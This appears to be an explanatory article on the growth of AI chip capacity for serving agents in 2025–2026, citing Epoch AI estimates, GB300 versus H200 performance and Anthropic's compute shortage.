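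Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that the amount of work all the AI chips sold to date could do for agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Their total peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the usual measure of supply, grew 2.6-fold. A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the 4.6-fold estimate.

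The measure of capacity for agents counts how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has a context of 262,000 stored tokens and adds about 1,000 new ones. To produce a new token, the chip has to read a large amount of stored context, so memory and the connections between chips matter as much as arithmetic. On this measure, one of Nvidia's GB300 chips can serve eight times as many requests as the older H200, which is a far bigger improvement than the one in peak arithmetic. The Blackwell family, which includes the GB300, supplied about 73% of the capacity for agents but only 50% of the peak arithmetic.

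This is theoretical capacity. When Epoch AI checked its performance model against real use of Kimi K3, a large open AI model, the GB300 reached about half the predicted speed. If every chip fell short by the same proportion, the growth rate would not change, but the shortfall may differ between chips.

Epoch AI also expects slower growth. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth in total capacity. Moving from the GB300 to Nvidia's next design should multiply capacity per chip by only about 2.2. Demand has been growing faster than this, at least at Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company's second-quarter revenue was nearly 15 times that of a year before, while its compute costs rose fourfold. Revenue is only a loose guide to how many tokens customers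 use, but the difference helps explain why Anthropic was short of compute even as its chips became much better at serving agents.
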